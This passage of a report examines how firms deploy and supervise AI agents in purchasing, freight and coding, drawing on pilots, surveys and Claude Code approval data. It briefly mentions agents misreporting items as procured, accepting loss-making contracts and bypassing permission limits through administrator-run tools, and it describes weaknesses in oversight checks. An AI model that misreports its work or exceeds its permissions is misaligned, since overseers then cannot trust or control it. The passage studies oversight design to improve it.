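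The system, based on GPT-4, finishes its task when it gives an answer. Planners still confirm the plan and see that it is carried out. The system answered about 90% of test questions correctly. That accuracy may be good enough when a planner can question a strange answer, but if the system moved servers without review, one wrong instruction in ten would be far too many.

### Walmart's supplier negotiations

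Walmart has let software negotiate with some suppliers since a 2021 pilot with the company Pactum. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Walmart, described the pilot in the Harvard Business Review article *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). A chatbot negotiated payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers in Canada, within limits Walmart set. It reached agreements with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5% on the spending involved.

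Walmart's target had been 20%, but comparing the result with a target does not show whether human buyers would have got better terms. For these suppliers, though, the realistic alternative was often no negotiation, because a buyer's time would have cost more than the likely savings. If a supplier declines, the existing terms can stay in place and little is lost. That makes the task safer to automate than an urgent purchase, where failing to agree could leave a warehouse without scanners.

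The pilot predates the language-model agents discussed here, so its agreement rate does not predict theirs. In simulated bargaining, modern agents reached agreement almost every time, but some accepted contracts that lost money.

### Freight agents at C.H. Robinson

C.H. Robinson, a large US freight broker, uses language-model agents for short, frequent tasks such as answering emailed price requests and entering orders. Each task ends with a visible event, such as a quote sent to the customer or an order saved in the transport system. In 2025 the company reported that its agents had performed more than three million shipping tasks.

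That count shows that the agents handle a large volume of work, but it comes without an error rate or a comparison group. A million quick quotes could include many that were too low, and the company might discover the loss only when it paid the carrier.

C.H. Robinson also uses agents to find out why a truck missed a pickup, and it has said that they perform about 95% of these checks. The rest presumably go to staff. The 95% figure does not measure how often the agents identify the correct reason or arrange the right new pickup. The company could measure this by comparing a random sample of the agents' conclusions, including cases that nobody complained about, with carriers' records.

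### What live cases and simulations can each show

Live operations produce problems that a test designer might never think of, such as an illegal onion contract or a supervising agent that overreacts when staff are slow to answer. They also last longer than most simulated tasks, which end after one conversation. Luna's attendance policy, for example, disappeared from view over months. Live operations also involve physical facts that a database leaves out, such as whether an oven can cook an egg.

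One shop's record is not enough to estimate how often failures happen. Nobody has published how many orders Mona placed correctly for each bad one, and reporters are more likely to write about an order for 3,000 gloves than about an ordinary delivery of milk. Some failures also go unnoticed. A week without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong and places 100 orders a week has a 37% chance of making no mistakes that week.

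Simulations can repeat the same task many times while changing one thing at a time. Anthropic changed several things at once and had only one business, so it cannot tell how much money its supervising agent, Seymour Cash, gained or lost. With several machines, it could have switched Seymour Cash on and off in alternate weeks at randomly chosen locations and compared the profits.

Anthropic's employees, who were Claudius's customers, tried to trick it for fun more often than ordinary shoppers would. A supplier negotiating with a purchasing agent may make fewer attempts but has more money at stake, so neither the failure rate nor the kinds of trick will carry over directly to procurement.

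A firm can combine the two methods by turning each live failure into a repeatable test. After an incident like Vendo's, it could recreate the dozens of simultaneous requests in a copy of its purchasing system. It could then run them 100 times with and without a required order number and count how many items the agent wrongly marks as procured.

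## Surveys and interviews with teams that run agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs published detailed accounts of their shops, but most companies keep such records private, so researchers have to ask the people who build agents how their firms run them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. All 20 interviewed teams had agents serving real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots.

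Respondents could skip any question, so the figures rest on very different numbers of answers.

| Finding | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 60 survey respondents | 68% |
| The agent runs at most four steps before it needs user input | 60 survey respondents | 47% |
| People check the quality of the output | 31 survey respondents | 74% |
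| A language model judges the output | 31 survey respondents | 52% |
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 20 interviewed teams | 16 teams |
| The team has no benchmark set | 20 interviewed teams | 15 teams |

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks, a course and events on AI agents, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample, a figure of 68% from 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

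None of the 20 interviews concerned purchasing, shipping or fraud. The nearest cases were an agent that prepares insurance requests and one that helps customer care staff. In the survey, only one respondent named supply chains. Of 69 deployed systems, 44% served finance or banking, but the published categories do not separate out fraud work.

### What counts as a person stepping in

Pan and colleagues describe the 68% as agents that run at most ten steps before human intervention, but they asked more broadly how many steps the agent could run "until user input is required", and the user could be another program. The 68% is therefore not the share of agents with an approval gate. For example, a chat agent that looks up three facts, answers and waits for the next question would count as needing input after four steps or fewer, although nobody has approved anything.

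The scanner agent, which does stop for an approval, would fall in the same group.

The 74% figure also needs careful reading because respondents could select several methods that gave them confidence in their system's output, including expert review and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Their answers do not show how many outputs people checked, or whether they did so before the agent acted.

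The fixed workflows are easier to interpret because the interviews describe them. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but cannot change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated copy of the system with automatic tests.

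Most of these teams could wait for a person with little trouble, because 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background and some processed requests hourly or overnight. A bank that must approve a card payment within seconds could not wait that long.

### How teams limit the damage

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software failures, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three other teams let their agents make changes in an isolated copy of the live system. One of those agents updates old code and tests its changes in the copy. The changes reach the live system only after software has checked them.

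One team put simplified functions, called wrapper interfaces, between the agent and its production tools. The agent can call these functions but cannot see or use the details behind them. In purchasing, a wrapper could offer "reorder a contract item" and hide the functions for changing vendors or payment terms.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This was difficult because the agent could bypass those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For example, a warehouse supervisor may have no access to salary files, but a search tool running under an administrator's account could still return one.

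Agents that served outside customers often had tighter limits, including approved document collections, fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. Two teams also used a second model to score the agent's answers. Experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

### Why teams often cannot tell whether the agent was right

A coding agent gets quick feedback because software can compile its code and run tests. The insurance team learns of mistakes only later, through consequences such as lost money or a delayed approval for a patient. If its agent prepared 50 requests a day and insurers took 30 days to reply, a faulty change to the agent's instructions could affect 1,500 requests before the first refusal arrived.

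The insurance team could find errors sooner with a benchmark set, a collection of past cases with known correct answers. But public data is scarce in regulated fields, and the team needed months to collect and label its own. Other teams had different tools and instructions for every client, so one set would not fit all clients. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, one started from scratch with expert answers and four adapted existing tests, logs or support tickets. The other 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

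Without a benchmark, a team also has trouble judging a new model before customers use it. Some interviewed teams found that a newer model broke a workflow built around an older one, so they kept both models running. A better model therefore does not automatically let a firm remove its checks.

### Whether the limits make agents reliable

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models or training. The interviews are good evidence that teams add limits to make agents reliable, but much weaker evidence that the limits work, because the study did not measure failure rates or compare similar agents with and without limits.

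The survey sampled only systems that reached real users, so it cannot show whether cautious and incautious teams failed equally often before launch. Causation could also run the other way, since a team with an unreliable agent has more reason to stop it after four steps.

The study also compares deployed agents with a larger set of 89 answers about agents at all stages, including prototypes and research projects. Agents in the larger set were allowed more steps before user input. This fits the explanation that teams reduce autonomy before launch. But Pan and colleagues did not follow the same agents over time, so the difference could also arise because simple agents are more likely to launch.

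The experiments on tool restrictions provide better causal evidence because they change the limits while keeping the tasks the same. In these experiments, some restrictions prevented harmful actions but also stopped legitimate work.

A limit on steps helps only if the person who takes over notices mistakes. At 99% success per step, an unchecked agent completes 61% of 50-step tasks without an error. If a person checks every ten steps and corrects 80% of the ten-step stretches that contain errors, the figure rises to 91%.

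### How people supervise coding agents

Usage logs record what people do, which may differ from what they report in a survey. The most detailed logs come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often people interrupted the agent between late 2025 and early 2026, and how often it stopped to ask them a question.

Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, but approved fewer actions in advance. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

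Other explanations are possible. Claude Code originally required approval by default, so some users may have needed time to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference was larger on harder tasks. The table lists the most common reasons, which Claude itself classified from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

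| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
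| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops are for questions rather than required approvals. A purchasing agent might similarly ask which of two scanners its supervisor prefers. The logs do not show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments or failed to ask when it should have.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper estimate because the classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but if each task used ten calls, up to 8% of tasks could contain an irreversible action.

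Nearly half of these calls were for software engineering. Anthropic warns that the change in supervision may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Unlike a programmer, who can undo a bad edit before release, a purchasing manager may not discover a bad order until the vendor has shipped it.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Later data suggests that many programmers paid little attention to approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most individual actions were probably safe.

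In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. The result also comes from the company that sells the automated check. Even so, it shows that an approval gate can catch very little. If the reviewer in the 50-step example caught 13.6% of faulty stretches instead of 80%, 65% of runs would have no errors, barely more than with no review.

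In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default in Claude Code, instead of asking the user before each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

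Purchasing would need a different check, because Claude Code's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, and almost every purchase order is directed outside the firm. The software would need the firm's own rules to tell a good order from a bad one. The difference between the two approval rates suggests that the manager's attention would be better used reviewing one complete scanner order, with its price and vendor, than approving every lookup.

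In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards, 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring and 30.8% reviewed its work step by step. These shares overlap because the same person may supervise different tasks differently. Checking afterwards suits unreleased code but comes too late to stop an instant payment.

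### What 2026 data shows about business operations

*How people are using Claude Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 33.4% of 1.2 million sessions with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, involved business processes and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and combining updates into a report. The data, from May 2026, does not include how often people interrupted the agent or approved its actions.

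Developers are also giving agents more ways to act. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* tracked 177,436 publicly available tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026, many of them for cryptocurrency. This growth contrasts with the read-only agents in the 2025 interviews, but 90% of downloads were for software and IT. The download data also doesn't show whether a person must approve each payment.

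*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) provides the closest evidence on operations. It covers 51 successful uses of AI at 41 organisations and is based mainly on interviews with executives and project leaders. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI did at least 80% of the work and people reviewed only exceptions or a sample, compared with 30% where people approved every output.

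The gain depends on the kind of work as well as the kind of review, so a firm would not necessarily more than double its gain by removing approvals. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that companies tend to use exception review for frequent tasks with recoverable errors, and full approval for regulated or risky ones. In their sample, the average gain was 80% in field service, where people typically approved every output, but 50% in claims processing, where they typically reviewed exceptions.

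Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee reliability. A logistics company in the study used AI to process more than 100,000 repair invoices a year with 85% accuracy, and cut the staff on that work from seven to two. If 85% is the share of invoices handled correctly, about 15,000 a year would still be handled incorrectly.

In ten of the 51 cases, agents completed multi-step tasks on their own, including some in procurement. These tasks were frequent, had a clear test of success and allowed people to correct mistakes. The sample contains only successes, so it cannot show how many similar projects failed.

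### Whether human involvement will last

Pan and colleagues argue that human involvement could remain a deliberate design principle. In the teams they interviewed, people supplied expert knowledge and judged results that software could not verify. Faster or more capable models would not necessarily remove the need for either.

The opposing view is that the 2025 figures mostly reflect 2025 models. Ten of the interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which are now far behind the strongest models. Anthropic argues that even existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. For coding, this supports the argument, though staff may also have learned to give better instructions.

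*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a position between these views. It holds that people cannot approve every action as tasks grow longer, and recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown it is reliable. People would still make decisions at defined points, depending on the risk and whether the action can be reversed. To follow this advice, a firm needs a record of the agent's errors, which most of the teams without benchmarks would find hard to produce.

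The disagreement depends largely on why a person is involved. If a buyer checks the scanner order because the agent often chooses an incompatible model, a more accurate agent would make that check unnecessary. But if the manager approves the order so that a named employee is accountable for spending $18,000, the firm would still have reason to require approval even if the agent were more accurate.
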